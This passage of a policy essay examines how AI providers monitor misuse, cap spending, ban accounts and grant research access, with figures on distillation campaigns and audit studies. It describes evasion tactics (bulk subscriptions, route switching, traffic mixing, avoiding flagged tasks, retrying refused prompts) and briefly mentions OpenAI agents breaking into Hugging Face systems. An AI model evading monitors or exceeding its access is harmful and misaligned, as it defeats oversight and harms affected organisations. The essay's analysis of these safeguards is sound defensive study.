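Forrester, a research firm that advises businesses, warned clients in June that the rule overrode their existing zero-retention agreements and that they could not opt out. A company that wanted to keep its agreement had to use an older model. Rules also limit who may read the material that many customers hold, such as a law firm's privileged documents or a drug company's safety reports. Before letting Anthropic store this material, these customers may have to notify their own clients and rewrite contracts.

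Forrester also noticed that the 30 days matched a period in a White House executive order about sharing new models with the government before release, and suggested that safety monitoring and government access were now closely related. The matching number is weak evidence of any connection, but the worry is reasonable because once a provider keeps records, a court or government can demand them.

By default, nobody at Anthropic can read the stored conversations. If the safety systems flag one, a small group of approved reviewers may open it, and a log they cannot alter records each access. These restrictions protect customers against casual snooping, but they don't help a customer who is legally required to let no outsider see the material.

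#### OpenAI's answer in August

On 19 August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promised to keep offering zero data retention and previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. OpenAI agreed with Anthropic that serious misuse may become clear only over several conversations. Its head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gave reporters the example of someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. Either conversation could be innocent, but together they might suggest an attack.

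The disagreement was over who should hold the text and who may read it. With Private Safety Processing, prompts and replies stay on the customer's infrastructure or are stored on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys that only the customer controls. Automated systems search them for patterns of suspected misuse. If they find one, OpenAI learns the category and severity of the suspected misuse, while the customer gets the full alert. OpenAI's staff do not see the content, except for images that may show child sexual abuse, which the company must report by law.

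#### Anthropic's compromise in September

Anthropic changed its approach the following month. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* described a system the company had worked out with more than 100 customers, including large banks. Customers can store the records in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys, while Anthropic's software searches a rolling period of traffic for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials. The software sends flags straight to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to review them. Anthropic does not charge for the system, but customers pay their cloud companies for the storage.

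The new system was not ready, so Anthropic temporarily offered eligible customers zero data retention on its Fable models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* extended this offer to Fable 5.2 in November, for internal business applications. Filters still check each request as it arrives, but for these customers Anthropic has given up the stored records that it called essential in the summer.

Anthropic's own evidence shows that this risk is real. The people behind the chikungunya application normally worked through a platform that used a zero-retention service to hide what its users were asking. Anthropic presumably considers a well-known bank much less likely to do this, and it chooses which customers are eligible. It again relies on knowing the customer because it can't see the content.

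### Who can act when the customer gets the flag

A usage record prevents further misuse only if someone who sees signs of misuse in it can also withdraw access. If records are stored with the customer, the people who see those signs may not be able to do so.

If someone has stolen one of the customer's API keys, the separation hardly matters. The customer wants to know about the theft, can cancel the key without the provider's help, and can tell more easily than the provider that none of its programs should have sent those requests. The separation usually matters little with a dishonest employee too, because the customer can look at the person's other work, ask their manager and close their account.

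If the customer is responsible for the misuse, warning the customer may not stop it. A firm that sells propaganda or builds spying tools could ignore the warning or use it to learn how to avoid triggering another. Only the provider can then cut off the firm's access.

Anthropic has kept the right to do so. Its enforcement systems still apply to all traffic, and it can withdraw zero data retention from a customer in response to misuse. But its description of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards doesn't make clear whether Anthropic would hear about a serious flag that a customer chose to ignore. If it would not, it would have to rely on outside tips and on its filters for individual requests, though it had argued that checking each request separately was not enough.

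OpenAI's design deals with this better, because OpenAI receives its own signal and can use it to decide whether to act. But the signal contains little information. At the rates in the earlier example, a provider that closed every flagged account would shut out more than ten honest users for each misuser. A short label such as "cyber, high severity" would not help it tell a tester hired by a hospital from a thief. Customers can share the text with OpenAI to appeal or explain themselves, but an honest customer that does so to correct a mistake must hand over the material it was trying to keep private.

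A neutral auditor trusted by both sides might help. The customer could show the auditor the disputed records, and the auditor could tell the provider whether the flag was justified without sharing the text. This would suit a bank or a hospital better than a doctoral student, who would struggle to pay for it.

Customers also need staff to review the alerts, which Help Net Security noted are now their responsibility. A large bank already employs people to investigate suspicious activity by its staff, but a small company may turn on the system because a client insists and then leave the alerts unreviewed.

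### The confidentiality of researchers' prompts

Researchers have another reason to care who can read their prompts, since the company that stores them may be working on the same problem. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) introduced the company's new biology laboratory and its first discovery. Claude found an enzyme system associated with repeated stretches of DNA, similar to those in CRISPR, the basis of gene-editing medicines. Anthropic said its scientists gave only high-level direction. About 950 Claude agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours.

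Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said that a team there had already found much the same thing but had not yet published it, and that the team had been sharing its research with Claude. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not read them (The Irish Times, *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026).

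The dispute continued into October. In Hunt (2026), *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Mestre called the result "essentially the same finding" but did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying. Mestre thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested.

The similarity is not good evidence that anything leaked. Scientists often make the same discovery independently, especially when they look for similar patterns in similar data. But the Copenhagen team cannot confirm Anthropic's reply. Anthropic holds the evidence that would settle the matter, such as a list of everyone who opened the team's conversations and a full account of Claude's training data. An outside auditor could check both. Anthropic already offers some organizations logs of when its staff have looked at their data, though a university research group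 with ordinary accounts may not qualify.

Prompts can also reach companies that the researcher never chose. Anthropic says that the Chinese company Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in one ten-day period. One was from an engineer who believed that only Moonshot's own model was handling the prompts. The engineer's prompts contained internal code and working passwords from several major companies, and investigators at Anthropic examined the material.

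Misuse investigations make this problem hard to avoid. In its September report, Anthropic mentioned as an advantage that "researchers inadvertently disclose secrets" in their prompts, and that these secrets can help defend against biological threats. To find such a secret, a reviewer has to read unpublished science, most of it harmless and some of it valuable to competitors. A university that held its own records would have the protection the banks asked for, as long as it could find people qualified to judge the flags and willing to investigate their colleagues.

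## Do allowances and revocation stop misuse?

Unlike a usage record, an allowance works even if nobody reviews it, because calls stop when the credit runs out. How much harm this prevents depends on how many tokens the harm requires compared with the honest work the provider wants to permit.

### What $1,000 buys

OpenAI's research program grants up to $1,000. Suppose another provider offered the same sum for a model priced like Claude Mythos 5.2, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and did not let anyone buy more. A short social media post might take 200 input tokens and 60 output tokens, which cost $0.004, so the allowance would buy 250,000 posts. A researcher who runs 10,000 prompts five times each, because the model's replies vary, needs 50,000 exchanges. If each exchange takes 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, the study costs $1,400, and the researcher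 runs out of credit with more than a quarter of it left.

Lowering the allowance to $100 would still let the spammer write 25,000 posts, but the researcher could finish only 7% of the study. A limit can stop the harm without blocking the research only when the harm takes more tokens than the research, and here it takes far fewer.

| Use | Assumed tokens | Cost | What $1,000 buys |
|---|---|---|---|
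| Short social media post | 200 in, 60 out | $0.004 | 250,000 posts |
| One dangerous technical answer | 1,000 in, 2,000 out | $0.09 | About 11,400 answers |
| Study of 10,000 prompts, five times each | 1,000 in, 500 out per exchange | $1,400 | 71% of the study |
| Agent working for 100 steps | 7.5 million in, 50,000 out | $62 | 16 tasks |

Two operations that Anthropic described in September show how much scale matters. The 8,913 known articles on the French advertising firm's fake news sites would have cost about $430 at 1,000 tokens in and 1,000 out per article, so a single $1,000 allowance would have covered them all twice. The dating company's 2.36 million messages would have cost more than $9,000 even if each were only as long as a short post, and $1,000 would have lasted about a day and a half. A cap would have forced that company to stop or find more accounts.

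A rate limit may do better than a cap on the total. Before the provider bans a spammer,

harmful replies = calls per day × days until the provider notices

With a limit of 1,000 calls a day, a spammer whom the provider catches after a week has generated 7,000 posts instead of 250,000. The researcher's 50,000 calls would take 50 days, which is annoying but doesn't ruin the study. The limit only works if the provider notices the spam, which again depends on someone reading the records.

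Neither limit helps much when a single answer can cause the harm. Someone who wants a working piece of attack code, or one missing step in a dangerous laboratory procedure, needs only one reply, which costs about nine cents. A limit still restricts how often that person can reword a prompt the model has refused. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 18% over 20 attempts and 95% over 300. But a limit of 20 calls would be too low for almost anyone doing research.

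Agents use up an allowance much faster because they normally reread their earlier work at every step. If the ten-exchange conversation priced earlier ran for 100 exchanges, it would use about 7.5 million input tokens and cost $62. The allowance would buy 16 tasks of this length, or about 110 if the provider discounted repeated text by 90%. An attacker who sent an agent against one organization after another would therefore run out fairly soon.

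An agent could still do serious damage in sixteen tasks. In CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, described an attack on a healthcare organization in Argentina. The attacker gave an agent only rudimentary instructions, and within 90 minutes it had found and exploited a flaw. Research on agents is also expensive, since giving an agent 100 such tasks, five times each, would cost about $31,000.

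### Distillation

Allowances work best against distillation, because a competitor normally has to collect a great many replies to train its own model.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* reported that Anthropic had told US senators and White House officials that operators linked to a fourth, Alibaba, used nearly 25,000 fraudulent accounts in a larger campaign. That campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026).

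If each exchange had 1,000 tokens of input and 500 of output, and cost what it would on Mythos 5.2, the companies would have needed this many allowances of $1,000:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Allowances needed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 5 |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | 96 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 364 |
| Alibaba | Nearly 29 million | 812 |

If a provider approved 500 researchers and each spent their full $1,000 limit, it would serve fewer than 18 million of these exchanges. Alibaba could not have run its campaign through such a program even if it had recruited all 500 researchers.

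The same limit would have done almost nothing against the accounts Alibaba used. Each made about 1,160 exchanges on average, worth about $32 at these prices. A cap low enough to stop them would also stop a student's pilot project. A spending limit therefore works against distillation only if the provider can also stop one company from posing as thousands of customers.

DeepSeek's campaign is a harder case because it was so small that it would have needed only five dishonest researchers, or one posing as five. Some of its prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer step by step. Others had Claude grade answers, and DeepSeek could use the grades to train a model by trial and reward. Selected replies like these are probably much more useful to a competitor than the same number of ordinary conversations, so the number of exchanges alone is a poor measure of what DeepSeek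 gained.

In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused the same four companies and two others, StepFun and Z.AI, of distilling American models. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), describes how the companies avoid limits. They buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers, which saves money because a subscription has a fixed price. They spread requests over several providers and cloud platforms, and switch routes automatically when one is blocked. They also check replies for signs of tampering by the provider.

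The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy. The volume of requests supports this only partly, since it doesn't show how much worse the Chinese models would have been without them. At least one passage also gets its dates wrong. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after mid-2025, and DeepSeek had released R1 in January 2025, so it could have used them for later versions of V3 but not for R1. Anthropic's figures are more specific, although Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses.

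The agencies recommend that providers look for new accounts that immediately use as much as they can, and for subscriptions with far more use than one person could need. They also suggest subtly altering the replies to suspected distillers to make them less useful for training. If a provider did this to an honest researcher by mistake, the researcher may publish false results, because altered replies are harder to notice than a blocked account.

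Banning a distiller does not recover the replies it has already collected. The distiller can keep training on them, and if it publishes the resulting model, the original provider cannot withdraw it. Anthropic also warns that models made this way are unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards.

### Unauthorized use of Claude Mythos Preview

Two weeks after Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Claude Mythos Preview since the day of the announcement. Bloomberg's source was anonymous, but the evidence included screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026).

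Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). The company added that it had no sign that the activity had spread beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. In its reply, it did not say whether it had noticed the unauthorized users before Bloomberg asked about them. They still had access when the story appeared, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (2026).

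The group reportedly used Mythos regularly, but not for cybersecurity, and avoided offensive tasks to avoid detection. If that is true, monitoring helped by discouraging the use that Anthropic feared most. The group's restraint would also explain how it could continue for two weeks, because a detector that looks for attempts to attack computers does not flag harmless prompts, even when the person writing them has no authorized access. To catch this group, Anthropic or its vendor had to notice that the callers were unauthorized.

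The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) called the incident a failure of vendor security as much as of Anthropic's control over its model. That is fair, but the failure still counts against the scheme, because a provider that admits organizations depends on how well each one controls its own staff and contractors. David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people probably had access and that someone was bound to let an outsider in. As with the copies of OPT-175B, the small risk from each person adds up when so many have access.

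Lindner also concluded that China must already have gained access, since a random online forum had. This is possible, but the forum's access is weak evidence of it.

Unlike the people who downloaded LLaMA, the forum's members never had the weights, so Anthropic could shut them out once it found how they were getting in. But two weeks is a long time to have access to a model that can find serious flaws in widely used software, and a group that wanted to attack someone could have done a great deal with it before Bloomberg published anything.

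### Stolen keys, resellers and replacement accounts

Other people get past the application by using someone else's account. Pogorelec (2026), in *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans*, reported on a study in which the security company Bitsight followed thousands of posts on 16 criminal forums from February to August. One seller offered an automated hacking tool that runs on stolen OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keys, so the victim of the theft pays for the attacks. The seller claimed that the tool had found 1,072 weaknesses on 199 machines, but Bitsight could not verify this.

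An allowance limits how much a thief can spend with a stolen key. A key with $1,000 of credit covers only 16 of the agent tasks in the table. A key to a large company's account may have no practical limit, and the company may not notice the theft until the bill arrives.

Resellers make access cheap as well as anonymous. One that Pogorelec described advertised open and commercial models at around ten cents per million tokens. At that rate, the 250,000 short posts that would use up a $1,000 allowance at the provider's prices would cost $6.50. A provider that sets its limits in dollars assumes that people pay its prices. The reseller's models may be less capable than Mythos 5.2, but a spammer hardly needs the best model.

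Resale also hides the user, because the provider sees the reseller's account with many people's requests mixed together. Anthropic found one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests to make the distillation harder to detect. Some of the people behind such requests, like Moonshot's customers, don't know they are using Claude. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026) reported Anthropic's allegation that Chinese companies used thousands of fraudulent accounts to pass such requests on. Closing those accounts would also cut off customers who had done nothing wrong.

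When Anthropic bans one of the accounts in such a network, a new one takes its place. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, reported that this happened within hours. For someone who uses one account at a time,

share of time with access = time before the ban / (time before the ban + time to replace the account)

If an account lasts ten days before the provider bans it and takes six hours to replace, its user has access about 98% of the time. Banning it after one day reduces that only to 80%. If the user needs 30 days to find another identity that will pass the provider's checks, accounts that last ten days give access 25% of the time, and accounts that last one day give it 3% of the time. With these numbers, making accounts harder to replace reduces access more than banning them sooner, though the two work best together. A network with thousands of accounts keeps access for more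 of the time than calculated here, because it can move its customers to accounts that are already open.

This is one reason the 11.4 million accounts Anthropic banned in the first half of 2026 are a poor measure of how many people it stopped. Many of the banned users may have returned the same day.

A program that takes applications should do better, because its operators can ask for documents that are hard to fake and keep a record of the people they have removed. But such programs also attract fraud, because offering researchers cheap or special access gives other people a reason to pose as researchers. Anthropic said in February that it had tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programs and startups because people who set up fraudulent accounts exploited these routes most often.

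A ban also has a drawback for the provider, because it ends the record of the user's activity. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running and before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model of its own, it could therefore see MiniMax move nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If Anthropic had closed every account immediately, it would have learned less, but MiniMax would have had fewer replies to train on.

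### When open models are a few months behind

Someone whom every provider has turned away can still download an open model. In July, Perrigo estimated that the best open models were three to six months behind the best closed ones. The benefit of turning attackers away therefore depends on how much less harm they can do with a model that far behind.

On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), which described a marked rise since September in attacks carried out with AI. The attackers used software originally written for authorised security testing. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC attributed the low cost of these attacks to the wide availability of this software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

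The NCSC did not say how many attackers used resellers and how many used open models. Better identity checks and faster bans could stop a good part of the attacks if most attackers relied on resellers, but providers could do very little if most used open models. An investigator who recovers an attacker's software can sometimes tell which model it called, so the NCSC and security companies could perhaps publish rough proportions. Those figures would be more useful for judging revocation than another count of banned accounts.

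Other evidence suggests that open models are popular with attackers. Loui said that CrowdStrike was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents. Many of them found older open models such as DeepSeek good enough, because the safeguards were easy to overcome and attackers could start again after a refusal. In Bitsight's study, mentions of open models climbed sharply. Pogorelec observed that skilled criminals were moving to open models because no provider checks requests or bans accounts when a model runs on a rented server.

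However, forum posts are only indirect evidence of what people use. All discussion of AI on the forums grew by 45%, and jailbreaking remained the biggest topic, so many members were evidently still struggling with models that refuse their requests. The trade in stolen keys also suggests that people still use such models, but it is weaker evidence than it might seem. A thief may want a closed model because it is better, or may just want someone else to pay for the computing.

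#### The case for delay

Supporters of restricted access can accept that attackers will eventually get the same capability. Anthropic meant Project Glasswing only to give defenders a head start. On 21 April, the day the unauthorized access became public, Mozilla said it had used Mythos Preview to find and patch 271 flaws in Firefox. An attacker who gets a similar model six months later will not find those flaws in an up-to-date copy of Firefox.

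The value of a delay depends on how quickly people use it. If they repair flaws at a steady rate,

share of flaws still open = (1/2)^(length of delay / time to repair half)

If defenders repair half of the remaining flaws every two months, a delay of three months leaves 35% of them open and a delay of six months leaves 12.5%. If they need a year to repair half, the same delays leave 84% and 71% open. A delay therefore helps an organization like Mozilla much more than it helps one that rarely installs updates.

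Many organizations are in the second group. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses in the attacks it had seen were new, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Organizations that left known flaws open for years probably would not have fixed them if a new model had reached attackers a few months later. More time does let people test a repair before they install it, and rushed repairs can be dangerous. CyberScoop reported that US policymakers were concerned about outages that seemed to come partly from the widespread patching of flaws found by AI.

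Delay can also help in ways unrelated to repairs. An attacker who runs an open model needs to rent suitable computers and set them up, which will discourage some of the less skilled. The NCSC added that current attacks are noisy and therefore fairly easy to detect, but warned that future tools might be stealthier. Delaying the switch to stealthier tools gives defenders more time to improve their own.

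#### The case that it changes little

Some security experts think that withdrawing a model achieves almost nothing if similar models are already available. Alex Stamos, the chief product officer of the AI security company Corridor and a former security chief at Facebook, said so in June, after the US government's order led Anthropic to shut down Fable 5. Stamos had reviewed Amazon's analysis of research on the model. *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, in the Winnipeg Free Press, reports that he found no risks beyond those of other public models, including Chinese ones. He said "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw any factual basis for the action.

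This supports Anthropic's own account of the flaws and comes from someone outside the company. If Stamos is right, withdrawing the model took away a tool that defenders had started to use without denying attackers anything they could not get elsewhere. The same argument about marginal risk applies here to withdrawing a model instead of releasing one.

However, Stamos was talking about Fable 5, which Anthropic had released with stronger safeguards than Mythos. The comparison would be different for Mythos Preview in April, when Anthropic considered it much better than public models at finding and exploiting flaws. The argument against revocation is strongest for spam and simple propaganda, which people could produce with models that have been public for years.

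Providers may also be able to lengthen the delay by slowing distillation. GLM and DeepSeek, the open models that Bitsight found criminals discussing, come from two of the companies that the US agencies accuse of distillation. The agencies also say that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3. If distillation helps these companies as much as the agencies believe, slowing it would give defenders more time to repair flaws. At a rate of half the remaining flaws every two months, an extra month would reduce the share still open from 35% after three months to 25% after four. How much distillation shortens the delay is uncertain, because the accused companies also do their own research.

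## What research is lost?

It is hard to measure how much research is prevented by application forms, spending limits and bans, because a study that nobody could carry out is never published. In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) counted the kinds of access that published work on AI safety had used and interviewed researchers about what they had been unable to do.

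### Five forms of access

Bucknall and Trager divide access to a model into five forms and cite published experiments that used each one. The last column of the table shows whether a researcher with an allowance of metered calls could run the experiment.

| Form of access | Example | Possible with metered calls? |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling: sending prompts and collecting replies | Attacking image generators with made-up words | Yes, though the provider decides whether to return probabilities |
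| Fine-tuning: training the model further | Training a model on feedback to improve its behavior | No, unless the provider also sells training |
| Inspecting: reading the model's internal numbers | Searching a model's activations for what it knows | No |
| Modifying: changing those numbers during a run | Copying activations from one prompt to another to find which parts of GPT-2 pick out a sentence's indirect object | No |
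| Background information: facts about the model, and related versions of it | Comparing versions saved during training to see how an ability develops | Mostly no, though an API may offer several sizes of a model |

The provider's servers compute a model's activations on every call but don't return them. The provider has good reason to withhold them, since someone with comprehensive access to them could approximately work out the weights.

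Bucknall and Trager checked the public APIs of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in August 2023. All three offered basic sampling, but only OpenAI returned probabilities, for at most five tokens at each position. OpenAI also had the only standard fine-tuning service, which covered just its base GPT-3 models. None of the three let outsiders inspect or modify anything inside a model.

### What researchers used and what they gave up

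Bucknall and Trager began their count with safety papers that five AI organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had published since 2020. They kept 30 of these and added 36 relevant papers that cited them.

| Field | Own organization's model | API | Published weights | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment (19 papers) | 11 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Evaluation (15) | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
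| Interpretability (25) | 14 | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| Robustness (7) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Only six of the 66 papers relied on an API alone, and five of those were evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it behaves. None of the six was about interpretability or alignment, the effort to make models behave as people intend.

Academics mostly had to use weights that others had published, as they did in ten of their 18 papers. Five other papers used an API, two used a mixture and one used an in-house model. Company researchers used their own organization's models in 26 of 37 papers.

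The search started from AI organizations' own papers, so these counts probably exaggerate how much safety research uses in-house models. They also show what researchers used, which may be more than they needed. A researcher at Anthropic has little reason to use a public API even when it would be enough.

The 12 interviews are better evidence of what was lost. Eight of the interviewees worked mainly in universities, and seven of them said access was a significant factor in which projects they pursued. One said the lab had passed over entire projects to avoid the limitations. Another wanted to study how fine-tuning changes a model's behavior, but the largest open models were too expensive and complicated to train. Without a practical way to fine-tune a model, this researcher would have to drop the project.

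Some questions can be studied only in the most capable models. For example, a researcher might tell a model that X stands for sunflowers and then continue the conversation using X. According to one interviewee, ChatGPT and GPT-4 had little trouble with this, but a large open model struggled. The interviewee doubted it was worth looking for the mechanism behind an ability in a model that barely had it.

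Missing information weakened some of the work that did go ahead, a problem eight interviewees raised. *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), by a writer called janus, attributed an OpenAI model's behavior to its training on human ratings. After publication, janus learned that the model had not been trained that way. Jerry Wei and colleagues left out a comparison between GPT-3 and InstructGPT, a version trained to follow instructions, because they could not tell whether that training was the only difference between the two.

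Interviewees who worked on evaluations were more satisfied. They said researchers could still learn plenty from prompts and replies, as long as they could automate the prompts and afford enough of them. For interpretability, one interviewee said "you'd need everything". But interpretability methods were not yet ready for the largest models, and most researchers were testing them on very small ones, so the field was losing less research in 2023 than its needs suggest. Bucknall and Trager left access to a model's internals out of the research interface they recommended, partly for this reason.

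Interviews with twelve selected researchers can show that limits on access prevent some projects, but not how often this happens. The interviews are also more than three years old, and both the closed APIs and the open alternatives have changed since.

### What has changed since 2023

Some forms of access have become harder to get. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tested models on OpenRouter, a service for calling many companies' models. Of 710 working endpoints, only 164, or 23%, returned log-probabilities. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reported that Google no longer provided log-probabilities with Gemini 3.0 Pro, and that Anthropic had never provided them for Claude.

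Limited API access has already made some experiments worse. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) describes a test that needs the probability a model gives to a particular action, with and without certain information in the prompt. Closed APIs did not provide that probability for text the researchers had chosen, so they asked the model whether the action was justified and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no", which they admitted was a weaker test. Of the closed models they tried, only GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini returned usable probabilities for the weaker test.

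Researchers can still estimate the missing numbers by asking a closed model the same question many times. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) suggests this method, although it is less efficient.

Open models have become a much better substitute. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) identified 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026 that used language models for research. Among papers that used a single family of models, the share using OpenAI's GPT models fell from 80.9% in 2023 to 44.2% in 2026. The share using open families reached 44.0%, and half of those papers used Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba.

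Dunivin warns against taking this as a general turn toward open science. Researchers at Chinese institutions had 2.23 times the odds of choosing an open model, and use of Meta's Llama fell between 2025 and 2026. Price, language and availability probably matter as much as a wish to inspect the weights. But many researchers evidently have an alternative to the closed APIs, whatever their reasons for choosing it.

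Models with downloadable weights suit researchers who use a model as a tool better than those who study a particular model. A hospital researcher who needs software to sort medical notes can often switch from GPT to Qwen, but someone who wants to know whether ChatGPT flatters its users has to study ChatGPT itself.

Lack of access also doesn't explain all the research that goes undone. *Modelpedia* (2026) collected 1,026 findings about models from papers accepted in 2024 and 2025 at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Most rested on measurements and comparisons. A minority rested on changing something inside a model to see what happened, which is usually better evidence of a cause. Most of that minority came from open models, whose weights anyone can alter, but measurements and comparisons were still the usual evidence for open models. The catalog is only a rough guide, because language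 models both extracted the findings and checked them.

### How much access an audit needs

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, published in November, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated three audits to measure how much different kinds of access help. A small neural network called a probe did the auditor's job. They varied how much access the probe had to the model's internals, how many queries it could use, and how large it was.

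In one audit, probes estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. Raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smaller probes. Giving the probes access to the model's internals reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is a property of the model's outputs, so observing more outputs gives a better estimate of it.

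Access mattered much more when the probe had to catch a dishonest developer, who answered some queries with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues scored the probe by the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen dishonest response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. When the probe saw only the model's final prediction, it scored about 0.5 however many queries it had. Seeing the raw number behind the prediction raised its score by 0.08 on average, and seeing the layer closest to the output raised it by another 0.06.

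The third audit is the most relevant to language models. It tested how well a probe recognized lies told by four open models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. On average, the probe scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no access to the model's hidden layers. With only 100 transcripts and access to the hidden layer closest to the output, it scored 0.92. With 3,000 transcripts and that layer, it scored 0.98. Access to deeper layers added very little.

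At Mythos 5.2 prices, 3,000 exchanges, each with 1,000 tokens of input and 500 of output, cost $84, well within a $1,000 grant. But thirty times as many transcripts did not quite make up for one missing layer, which suggests that a larger grant would have been a poor substitute for deeper access.

Deeper access was less useful for unfamiliar lies. Goyal and colleagues trained the probes on lies the models were instructed to tell. With all the transcripts and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 on those lies to 0.67 on other kinds, such as when a model denied knowing something to a user who had announced a harmful purpose. For some kinds of lie, giving the probe more access to the model lowered its score, perhaps because it learned details specific to its training lies.

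The first two audits used small classifiers trained on artificial data, and a better probe might need less access. The exact exchange rates therefore probably won't apply to a commercial model. The differences between the audits are more informative, because they show that no single level of access is right for all research.

Real investigators sometimes get less access than any of the simulated ones. Goyal and colleagues report that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, the only outside investigation was by three researchers, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. The researchers could not query the main model involved.

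### Results that nobody can repeat

Access also has to last if other scientists are to check the results.

Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, tried to repeat published work on OpenAI's models. They started with 85 papers from two leading 2024 software engineering conferences, 69 of which used those models. Only 18 of the 69 seemed to come with complete code and data, and the team could get only five of those to run. They repeated each experiment up to 30 times, or until they had spent about $500. They partly reproduced the results of two papers and could not reproduce those of the other three.

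The largest gap was in a study of how well GPT-4 translates computer programs between programming languages. The original paper reported that 79.9% of translations from Python succeeded. In 15 new runs, the success rate never exceeded 56%. The paper did not specify the version of GPT-4, so the team had to pick one. The difference may come from the version or from something else in the reconstructed experiment.

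Authors caused most of these failures. Of the 85 papers, 35 shared no code or data and another 15 shared too little to be useful. Publishing the weights of GPT-4 would not have helped with any of those 50 papers. Retired models were a problem in at least four of the 18 papers that had seemed complete, and this was the only obstacle specific to commercial models.

*Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025) found that, since 2023, researchers in that field had become better at sharing code that runs, but problems with access, legal terms and model versions had become more common. It attributed the increase in these problems partly to the use of proprietary APIs.

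Medicine has the same problem on a larger scale. In *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) found 8,931 uses of specific models in the abstracts of 5,242 papers published between 2022 and March 2026. Nearly 78% involved commercial models with closed weights. In 42% of cases, the provider had retired the model before the paper came out or was due to retire it within two years of publication.

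Academic publishing is slow compared with the life of a model. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 3.5 in October 2025, 16 months after releasing it, and 57 of the 172 papers that used it appeared after its retirement. OpenAI planned to retire the original GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, also after 16 months.

Wolfrath and colleagues did not try to rerun any of the studies, so their figure of 42% measures how many results are at risk, not how many would fail. The figure may also be too low, because a provider can change a model without changing its name. One of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees complained that a model can change without notice halfway through an analysis. Even people who study the problem find commercial models hard to avoid. Wolfrath and colleagues, for example, used GPT-4o to extract the model names from the abstracts.

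*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) proposes that researchers use open models wherever possible, and that journals could reject papers that use a closed model unless they justify the choice and deal with the problems it causes. It makes an exception for studies about a closed model, since they have to use that model.

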